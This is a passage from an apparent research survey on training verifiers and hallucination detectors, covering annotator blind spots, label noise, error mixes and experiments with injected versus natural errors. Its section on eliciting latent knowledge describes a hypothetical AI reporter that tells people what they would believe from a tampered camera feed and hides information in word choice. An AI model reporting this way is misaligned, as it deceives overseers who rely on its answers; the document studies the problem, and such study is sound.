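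Ten of her 100 labels are wrong. An annotator who can judge every claim but presses the wrong button at random 10 percent of the time makes about as many mistakes, but a majority vote corrects most of them. A vote of three such annotators is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. A verifier can also average out these random mistakes without repeated labels if it is trained on enough similar claims.

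To write the difference down, let y(x) be 1 if x contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. When annotators flip labels at random with probability η, the average label is

η + (1 − 2η) y(x)

which is higher for errors than for correct claims as long as η is below one half. When they have a blind spot and pass whatever they can't judge, the average label is

k(x) y(x)

where k(x) is 1 if they can judge x and 0 if they can't. Inside the blind spot the average is 0 whether or not the claim is false. Collecting more labels from the same people only measures that 0 more precisely.

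Annotators who know different things can help, but a majority vote discards what only one of them knows. It is better to let annotators answer "can't judge" and leave those claims out of training. In the example, this removes all ten wrong labels, and the verifier may be able to apply what it learned from the 60 labelled claims to the 40 unlabelled ones.

Scoring annotators by agreement discourages them from admitting that they can't judge a claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same point about models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing always beats abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and giving 0 for "I don't know". The same rule would work for the annotator. Three quarters of her 40 unfamiliar claims are true,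 so passing them all earns an average of 0.75 points each under ordinary scoring. With t = 0.9, each mistake loses her 9 points and the average falls to −1.5, so she does better to admit that she can't judge.

Theoretical guarantees for verifiers often assume that the labels have no blind spots. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study a learner that receives solutions with the first faulty step marked by a perfect verifier. If that perfect verifier belongs to a finite set H of candidates, then

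(log |H| + log(1/α)) / ε

labelled solutions are enough to learn a verifier with an error rate of at most ε, except with probability α. With a million candidates, a 5 percent error rate and a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 370 solutions. But the proof uses the perfect verifier only as a source of labels. If an annotator's consistent but mistaken rule is also in H, the same number of her labels yields a verifier that agrees with her at least 95 percent of the time, mistakes included.

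Marked errors are nevertheless essential. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model a possible world as a set of true statements and ask whether a detector can eventually tell if a generator produces statements outside that set. For most collections of possible worlds, no detector can do this from true statements alone, however many it sees. It may settle on a rule that accepts every truth along with some falsehoods, and no true example can contradict such a rule, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains for the related problem of identifying a language.

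Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection once the detector also receives labelled falsehoods. They assume that the labels are correct and eventually cover every statement. Annotators with a blind spot violate this assumption because they mark no errors there. A verifier that accepts false statements in the blind spot would therefore never be corrected.

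### Plausible to a person, probable under a model

Even when every label is correct, the labeled mistakes can differ from the ones the generator makes. A person inventing a faulty solution might drop a minus sign, which a strong generator may almost never do. The generator may instead write that the general case follows in the same way when it doesn't. A mistake's plausibility to a person is different from its probability under the generator, and that probability determines which mistakes the verifier has to handle in use.

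Let T be the distribution of solutions in the training set, G the distribution the generator produces, and ℓ the verifier's loss on one solution. Its average loss in use is

E_G[ℓ(x)] = E_T[(G(x) / T(x)) ℓ(x)]

so each training example should count in proportion to how much more often the generator produces it than the training set contains it. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1.

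This example has two kinds of error, slips in calculation and unjustified steps, and two verifiers. Verifier A catches 95 percent of slips but only 40 percent of unjustified steps, while Verifier B catches the two kinds at more similar rates. The last two columns give the share of all errors each verifier would catch.

| Verifier | Slips caught (%) | Unjustified steps caught (%) | 80% slips, 20% unjustified | 20% slips, 80% unjustified |
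|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 84 | 51 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 78 | 72 |

If four fifths of the errors in the training set are slips, A looks better. But A catches barely half of the generator's errors if their mix is the opposite, and B is then far better. A larger training set with the same mix would make a developer more confident in the wrong choice. The mix would matter less if one verifier were good at catching both kinds of error, so the problem is most serious when limited data or capacity forces a trade-off between them.

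Reweighting would correct the choice here by giving each slip a weight of 0.25 and each unjustified step a weight of 4. But 1,000 flawed solutions weighted this way carry only roughly as much statistical information as 308 drawn from the right mix. Reweighting also needs an estimate of G/T, which is hard to get when people wrote the errors. It fails if the training set contains no unjustified steps, because there are none to weight. It also can't repair a blind spot, where it would only give more weight to wrong labels.

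The mix can also change because of the verifier. Balcan and colleagues consider a reasoner that backs up and tries another step each time the verifier rejects one. Their basic guarantee no longer applies, because the reasoner queries the verifier repeatedly and because its new attempts may be unlike the training data. If a verifier has a 5 percent chance of accepting each flawed attempt, independently of the others, and a reasoner submits twenty flawed attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be accepted.

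Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution. Such a verifier protects against changes in the reasoning but not in the problems. Learning one requires a reasoner that supplies guaranteed correct solutions, so somebody still has to know them. If the learner sees only one of each problem's many correct solutions, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H|, rather than to its logarithm as in the basic guarantee.

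### Predicting the annotator instead of the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme hypothetical case of a model that knows more than its annotators. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but a person who sees only the video wouldn't know about it.

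The developers then train a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They use cases simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. On cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people make systematic mistakes in their labels, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

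A verifier can likewise predict either whether a step is wrong or whether the annotator would mark it wrong. In the example of the 100 claims, a verifier that could identify all 30 errors would be penalised for flagging the ten the annotator missed.

Better labels would only partly solve this problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the most careful reasoning people can do. AI assistants could extend human understanding further, but teaching people everything the predictor knows might take much more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt the best available model of the world outright. That model might have no concept corresponding to "diamond", and then it wouldn't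 help anyone answer the question.

Other replies change the training so that it favours honest reporters. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, held a contest for such ideas. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 entries into families and gives a counterexample to each. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would believe. Another family rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words or in answers people can't check.

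These counterexamples show that a human simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that keep working as models become more capable. They also say it is plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly. Moreover, training may not always find the rule with the lowest loss. Gradient descent adjusts computations that a model already has, and a pretrained model may have a usable notion of truth that a few wrong labels don't displace.

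It is unclear how many wrong labels are too many. Christiano and colleagues think label errors are a more tractable problem than choosing between reporters with equal loss. They suggest penalising only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, training a critic to point out where the human might be wrong, and rechecking the labels that most influence the result. They estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Real datasets have far higher error rates; about 7 percent of the fact-checking labels that Seo and colleagues re-examined were wrong. But the estimate is for a worst case, and ordinary verifiers may tolerate more errors.

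### Errors in writing and errors in judging

Kalai and colleagues connect how often a model writes errors to how well it could recognise them. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. They then turn the generator into a classifier, which accepts a text if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test is half valid texts from the training distribution and half errors drawn uniformly at random from E. If err is the generator's error rate and err_iiv the classifier's ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

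err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the generator's output above it.

The proof uses the fact that the classifier's error rate is the average of the share of valid training text it rejects and the share of possible errors it accepts.

1. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the generator writes accepted errors at least as often as the classifier accepts errors in the test.
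2. By the definition of δ, the share of training text below the threshold is at most δ more than the share of the generator's output below it.
3. The generator's output below the threshold consists of errors and valid texts. There are at most |V| valid texts there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up gives the inequality. For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the version for questions is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time and δ is 0.01, the generator must be wrong at least 38 percent of the time.

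In a result closely related to the birth-year example, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Removing errors from the data would not prevent this. Further training can, because the model is calibrated (δ is small) only while it still fits the distribution of its training text. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything outside a small database makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so the bound barely constrains its error rate.

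The inequality also implies that a calibrated generator with few errors can recognise most random errors. It offers much less reassurance about the generator's natural errors, because this classifier by definition accepts any error that the generator writes with a probability above 1/|E|, and those are the errors the generator is most likely to write. A separately trained verifier might still catch them, but the inequality doesn't show how well, and it doesn't involve human labels.

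### Which parts can be tested

Researchers can test the two-by-two table's predictions on claims with known answers. They would first establish what the annotators and the model know, then train verifiers on the annotators' labels and test them against the truth. If the argument holds, training on claims that the model knows and the annotators don't should make the verifier worse at catching errors than it was before. Sorting claims by what a model knows is the hard part. Li and colleagues describe several methods, such as checking whether repeated answers agree and training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, but find that most measure only the outward boundary, so a claim could end up in the wrong column because of how it was phrased.

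The effect of the error mix is easier to isolate, because researchers can train verifiers on sets of the same size with different mixes and test them all on the generator's natural errors. Experiments that fine-tune models on unknown facts or train verifiers on injected errors test parts of both arguments. Calibration is even easier to test, since δ requires only comparing samples of training text with samples of the generator's output.

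Researchers can distinguish a verifier that predicts the truth from one that predicts its annotators' labels only in cases where the annotators are wrong and someone else knows the answer. They can create such cases by giving annotators less time or information than the experts who supply the gold labels. A verifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes even where it has the knowledge to avoid them is acting as a human simulator. If it doesn't repeat them, that is evidence only about problems that some person can solve, because a problem that nobody can solve or check has no gold label to test the verifier against.

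## Experiments on training data that do not match the model

Researchers have to find out what a model knows before they can study what happens when training data go beyond its knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions based on Wikidata, a public database. They asked each question using ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, plus 16 answers sampled at random. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They then sorted the questions by how often the model answered correctly.

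| Category | When the right answer appears | Example | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | In every likeliest-word answer | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24 |
| Maybe known | In some likeliest-word answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23 |
| Weakly known | Only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17 |
| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? | 36 |

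The categories were fairly reliable. Even after fine-tuning, the model got at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions right. But the method detects only the knowledge that these prompts could draw out, so the model's parameters may contain some of the "unknown" facts.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, varying the share of facts unknown to the model from none to all. The test questions didn't appear in training, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew, and the team treated a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination.

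The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts were nearly harmless, and removing them changed little. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and by then they did real damage. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

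If half the facts in the training set are unknown to the model, learning all of those unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stop to 38.8 percent at the end. Training only on unknown facts did far more harm, with accuracy on highly known questions falling from 95.6 percent at the early stop to 55.8 percent at the end. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning unfamiliar locations can make a model worse at naming founders.

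Replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" made the model more accurate on the questions it answered, but it got fewer questions right overall. With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, and longer training no longer reduced that accuracy. It correctly answered only 36 percent of all test questions, against 43 percent for the model that answered everything. Compared with that model, it gave about three fifths fewer wrong answers and a sixth fewer right ones.

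Training only on maybe-known facts gave higher overall accuracy (43.6 percent) than training only on highly known facts (40.5 percent), mostly because the model got better at other maybe-known questions. If the same holds for verifiers, labels on material the model partly knows are more useful than labels on material it knows well. This is very uncertain, since these experiments used one model and short answers, and trained the model to state facts rather than judge them.

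### Bluffing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to bluff, giving answers without a basis in what it knew, as the argument about imitation predicts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models but a different cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. In the main runs, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained no unknown facts.

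They then invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely, but with a million facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. If training on unknown facts simply taught the model to bluff, both sets should have done equal harm. Mixtures of names and codes did intermediate harm. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures, and 10.3 for realistic names.

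Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between similar names. In their simplified account of how a model stores facts, one training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y to an old question by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the vectors for answer y and for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the model's internal representations of the new subject and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes it slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece too, while teaching it the same about a random code hardly changes its answer for Milan.

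The more effective remedy fits the explanation. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Penalising changes in its weights had a much smaller effect.

These results are strong evidence against bluffing as the main cause of this drop. It is less clear how interference between names would explain the damage Gekhman and colleagues saw on unrelated types of questions. The drop also covers only questions the model used to get right, so these measurements leave out the questions it could never answer, where bluffing matters most.

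### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions. They proposed that a model which can't tell unfamiliar training examples apart learns one response to all of them, namely the one with the lowest total loss:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the training signal for example i, and L is the loss. At test time, the model should default to P_unf on unfamiliar questions.

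In one test with Llama 2 7B, the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set all had B or C as the answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the model then split its probability between B and C. When all four letters were equally common among those training answers, it spread its probability over all four.

In another test, Kang and colleagues gave two models the same number of "I don't know" labels. One model received them on the questions it couldn't answer and learned to decline unfamiliar questions. The other received them on random questions, and how often it declined was unrelated to whether it could answer. So "I don't know" labels are useful only if someone first finds out which questions that particular model can't answer.

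Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. When a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since abstaining was never better. It learned to abstain when abstaining scored 0 instead. Under that rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.6.

In the most relevant experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two verifiers, which they call reward models. In both training sets, half the familiar examples were right answers and half were wrong. The unfamiliar examples were all right in one set and all wrong in the other. Both verifiers could separate right from wrong on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the verifier whose unfamiliar examples were all right drifted towards approving everything, and the other drifted towards rejecting everything.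 This matches the theory's prediction that when an annotator can check a type of claim and a verifier can't, the verifier learns only how often such claims are right.

For long texts, the choice of which model's output to label mattered a great deal. Kang and colleagues built two verifiers on Llama 2 7B, one trained on that model's own texts and the other on texts from GPT-3.5. They labelled both sets with FActScore, the automatic fact-checking pipeline, and used each verifier as the reward for a Llama 2 generator.

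| Generator's training | True facts in biographies (%) | True facts in plot summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47 | 45 |
| Reinforcement learning, verifier trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning, verifier trained on Llama 2's texts | 64 | 80 |

Llama 2 is usually wrong when it writes about something it doesn't know, so a verifier trained on its texts learns to distrust whatever it can't check. Texts from an independent model don't reliably teach this, and the verifier trained on GPT-3.5's texts badly overrated unfamiliar material. More accurate labels wouldn't have helped, because the problem comes from correct labels that the verifier can't understand.

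The better generator wrote about as many true facts as the other and far fewer false ones, so it didn't get its score just by saying less. But GPT-3.5's texts also differ from Llama 2's in style and in the mistakes they contain, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each trivia question six times and kept only the questions that a model always or never got right. They then reworded the prompts for the questions it always got right. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in ordinary prompts, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be factual and precise. Depending on the model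 and the prompt, 4 to 24 percent of answers to these questions were wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions.

When instructed to be accurate despite any problems in the text, the model corrected between 9 and 51 percent of these errors. The same instruction helped in at most 3.2 percent of cases on questions the model never got right. An annotator would mark both kinds of answer "wrong" and could not tell from the text which kind each one was.

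The models also tended to make errors on different questions. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The sets of questions that two models knew had an overlap of about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.6 on the other. For errors on questions that both models knew, the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.36. If each model made 100 such errors, they would have between 18 and 53 in common.

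Simhi and colleagues found a reason to train error detectors on the mistakes of the model they will check. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations, using either the model's own errors or plausible wrong answers that Mistral had invented. The classifiers trained on the model's own errors did better for all three models. They could also often predict an error from the question alone, which a classifier can't learn to do from wrong answers added after the question.

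The comparison somewhat favours training on the model's own errors, because the test set consisted of such errors. The two training sets also differed in more than the source of the errors, since the model always knew the right answer in the model-specific set, while the generic set was built without regard to what the model knew. The experiment supports using model-specific data but doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

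Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, added the model's certainty as a second dimension. They first checked the split between ignorance and error by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations as it answers, and can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Steering reduced errors on known questions by as much as 22 percent, but improved results on unknown ones by less than 8 percent. They then looked for errors that a model made with high certainty despite knowing the answer, and found them at rates of 9 to 43 percent. Some existing methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these high-certainty errors, so a good average score can hide this weakness.

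### Errors that repeat

Many automatic detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that this check misses. It defines an error as self-consistent if the model's likeliest answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer.

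The difficulty is easiest to see with semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If a model gives five different birth years three times each, H is log 5, or about 1.6. If it gives the same year 15 times, there is one group with p_c = 1 and H is 0. That is the lowest possible value, and it is the same whether the year is right or wrong.

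Tan and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, and only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, as did classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, which scored 0.75 to 0.86 on those errors.

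Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors. Some of them could be faults in the answer key, since a model that reliably gives the correct answer would be marked wrong every time the key is wrong. But another accurate model would then give the same answer, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

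The small overlap suggests using a second model to help catch the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answer and trained another classifier on the second model's activations. Combining the two classifiers raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, and one with 70 billion helped more. People can also serve as the second reader if they don't share the first model's misconceptions.

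### More facts or better judgement

Models have become more accurate on factual questions, but not necessarily better at recognising what they don't know. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most of the gains on simple factual questions came from storing more facts. They suspect that models may never be able to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones.

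A well-calibrated model can still give its right and wrong answers the same confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, and it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed. They simulated a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5 percent of the rest are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At 0.85 it withholds about 28 percent, and the share drops below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

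They also compared leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more careful ones gave up many right answers. None came close to doing well on both counts. These results are consistent with their account, but a comparison at one point in time can't show how each model improved. Other researchers believe that models represent truth internally and that better methods will find it. Yona and colleagues doubt this is true of rare facts, and would rather have models say how sure they are than choose between answering and refusing.

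"I don't know" can be a correct answer for one version of a model and a wrong one for the next. Yona and colleagues point out that training a model to say it doesn't know something it does know teaches it false uncertainty. While an ordinary label on a claim stays correct until the fact changes, a label about what a model knows has to be made again whenever the model changes, and an annotator can't supply it without testing the model first.

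### Invented mistakes and natural ones

Injecting mistakes into correct text is cheap, and nobody has to label them separately because whoever made the change knows where it is. In 2021 this was a common way to train detectors for errors in news summaries. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) tested two versions. One applied fixed rules to good summaries, such as swapping names, numbers or pronouns, which might change "iPad" to "iPhone". The other took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model and treated any new information in it as false.

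Summarisation systems made rather different mistakes. One wrote that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. It had compressed two facts into one, not swapped a name. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries, 60 percent of errors introduced something that wasn't in the article, while most errors on CNN/Daily Mail distorted information that was.

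Detectors trained on injected errors scored over 90 percent on new injected errors for CNN/Daily Mail, and did similarly well for XSum. The table shows the best results on natural errors, where guessing would score 50. Goyal and Durrett made separate injected sets for the two news sources, but all the human labels came from XSum.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail (%) | XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based changes, about 50,000 examples | 76.7 | 53.6 |
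| Low-ranked paraphrases, about 40,000 examples | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| Human labels on 2,000 XSum summaries | 55.9 | 78.7 |

On XSum, training on 2,000 human-labelled examples worked far better than training on twenty or more times as many synthetic ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, the same human labels helped very little, while synthetic examples made with rule-based changes worked well. The match between the errors in training and those in use seems to have mattered more than who supplied the labels. More detailed labels also helped. On XSum, a detector trained on one human verdict per summary scored 65.6 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for one trained on labels that marked the wrong words.

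The CNN/Daily Mail result is also the best evidence here for using injected errors. They can be useful when they resemble the errors the generator makes, although 76.7 percent is far below the detectors' scores on injected errors.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether imitating models' errors more closely would solve the problem, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They read the multiplication errors that fine-tuned models made and wrote rules to reproduce them, such as dropping a carry or changing a digit. For Sudoku, they injected illegal moves and moves that didn't yet follow from the board.

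Wu and colleagues put one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions. Each error was followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error. They then cut off solutions just after the first error and checked whether the trained models detected it.

| Model and task | Injected errors noticed (%) | Natural errors noticed (%) |
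|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

The models didn't always fix the errors they detected. Qwen corrected 99 percent of injected multiplication errors but only 40 percent of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step. The training improved final accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

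A poor choice of rules can't easily explain this. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and ran the injector 10,000 times at the point where each error occurred. For 95 to 99 percent of the errors, at least one run reproduced the error exactly. The training set contained the right sorts of error, but the injector inserted them whether or not the model would have gone wrong at that point.

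A likely explanation is that most injected errors occur at steps the model would have gotten right, so it assigns the wrong step a low probability. A model can learn to use that low probability as a sign of error. This sign is mostly missing from its natural errors, which are steps it assigned a high probability. The reweighting formula corrects the mix of error types, but that wouldn't help if the weights ignore where in a solution each error occurs.

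These were very small models on toy tasks, and they were checking for errors made by a model trained from the same base model. Some of the natural errors might be surprising to a separate verifier with different habits. Wu and colleagues also asked language models to inject more realistic errors, but in early experiments the models often announced the mistake or made one that looked unnatural.

A benchmark made of injected errors can also make a detector look much better than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector on HaluEval, whose errors come from a language model told to hallucinate. It reached an F1 score of 99.6 percent, but the same approach scored between 66 and 69 percent on benchmarks with natural errors. When the team plotted the answers' representations, HaluEval's false answers formed a visibly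 separate cluster from its true ones, while natural errors blended in with correct answers.

HaluEval is easier in other ways too. Its question-answering passages average 344 characters, compared with 9,300 in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, so the source of the errors can't explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues also object that injected labels are less reliable than they look, because a model told to hallucinate may produce a true answer, and the supposedly correct examples may contain natural errors that nobody has marked.

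TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 items with natural answers from three models. People labelled every sentence, with up to six annotations per item. To find enough errors without paying annotators to read thousands of correct answers, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference. This filter leaves the answers unedited, but it probably underrepresents errors in which a single word makes an otherwise correct answer wrong. The Hard2Verify proofs also contain only natural errors, which is part of why they were so expensive to label.

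Chen and colleagues also trained detectors on deliberately faulty labels. Mistakes that depended on an example's content hurt detection significantly, but random mistakes did not. This supports the theoretical distinction between an annotator's blind spots and accidental errors.

### Where people's judgement entered

The theory is about annotators, but most of these experiments used cheaper substitutes for them. The table lists the sources of the mistakes and labels in the experiments on verifiers and other error detectors.

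| Experiment | Source of the mistakes | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, long texts | Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 | Automatic fact-checking |
| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | The tested models, or Mistral on request | Answer keys |
| Tan and colleagues | The tested models | A language model with an answer key |
| Goyal and Durrett | Rules, a paraphrasing model and summarisers | Rules for injected errors, people for natural ones |
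| Wu and colleagues | Rules written by the researchers, and fine-tuned models | Programs |
| Chen and colleagues, TRIVIA+ | Three language models | People |

For Goyal and Durrett's experiments and for TRIVIA+, people labelled mistakes that a model had already made. Nobody asked them to invent mistakes or rate how plausible they were. Wu and colleagues came closest to using people's sense of what a mistake looks like, because they wrote their rules by hand. But they wrote them after studying real model errors, and they tuned how often each type appeared by checking a model's final accuracy. Mistakes that an annotator imagined would probably resemble a generator's less closely, though Wu and colleagues' experiment didn't measure this.

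None of these experiments compares how plausible a mistake seems to people with how probable it is under a generator. To test this, researchers could ask annotators to invent wrong next steps for a set of partial solutions and rate how likely each step is, then compute the generator's probability for each one. They could also train one verifier on the invented errors and another on an equal number of the generator's own. If the ratings tracked the probabilities and both verifiers caught equally many natural errors, there would be much less reason to worry about annotators' expectations. Their knowledge would still be a concern, because people can write convincing mistakes only in subjects they understand.

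## Experiments comparing human labels with automatic ones

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether human step labels, which cost more than automatic ones, produce better verifiers. The answer depends on how they measure the verifier. In best-of-N selection, the verifier picks one of N solutions, as in Cobbe's experiments, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. In error location, the verifier has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there isn't one. Verifiers trained on human labels have had mixed results in best-of-N selection. They have done much better in error location, especially on hard problems, although verifiers trained on the best automatic labels now outperform them there too.

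### Step labels against final answers

Uesato and colleagues ran an early comparison on GSM8K, the school word problems that Cobbe's contractors had written. They trained one verifier on nearly 700,000 solutions, 96 for each training problem, which a program had labelled by their final answers. They trained another on 9,856 step labels that annotators gave to 1,560 solutions, all to problems where the generator's most common answer was wrong. The most common of 96 answers was wrong on 22.3 percent of test problems. Using the outcome-trained verifier lowered this to 14.8 percent, and using the step-trained one lowered it to 14.1 percent.

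The human labels lowered the error rate by 0.7 points. This figure is hard to interpret because the step-trained verifier started from the parameters of the outcome-trained one, so it had learned from both kinds of label. Uesato and colleagues also tried labeling steps automatically by matching the numbers in intermediate calculations. With these labels, the error rate was 15.9 percent, slightly worse than with outcome labels alone.

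The outcome-trained verifier learned something about individual steps, although its labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its judgements of steps agreed with annotators' step labels 85 percent of the time, but its judgements of whether the final answer would be right agreed with the outcome labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

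Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for step labels. They used verifiers built on GPT-4, harder problems from MATH, and the 800,000 labels of PRM800K. For each of 500 test problems, the generator produced 1,860 solutions. The step-trained verifier picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome-trained verifier and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. Its lead grew as the number of solutions rose. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the three methods scored 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 percent, respectively.

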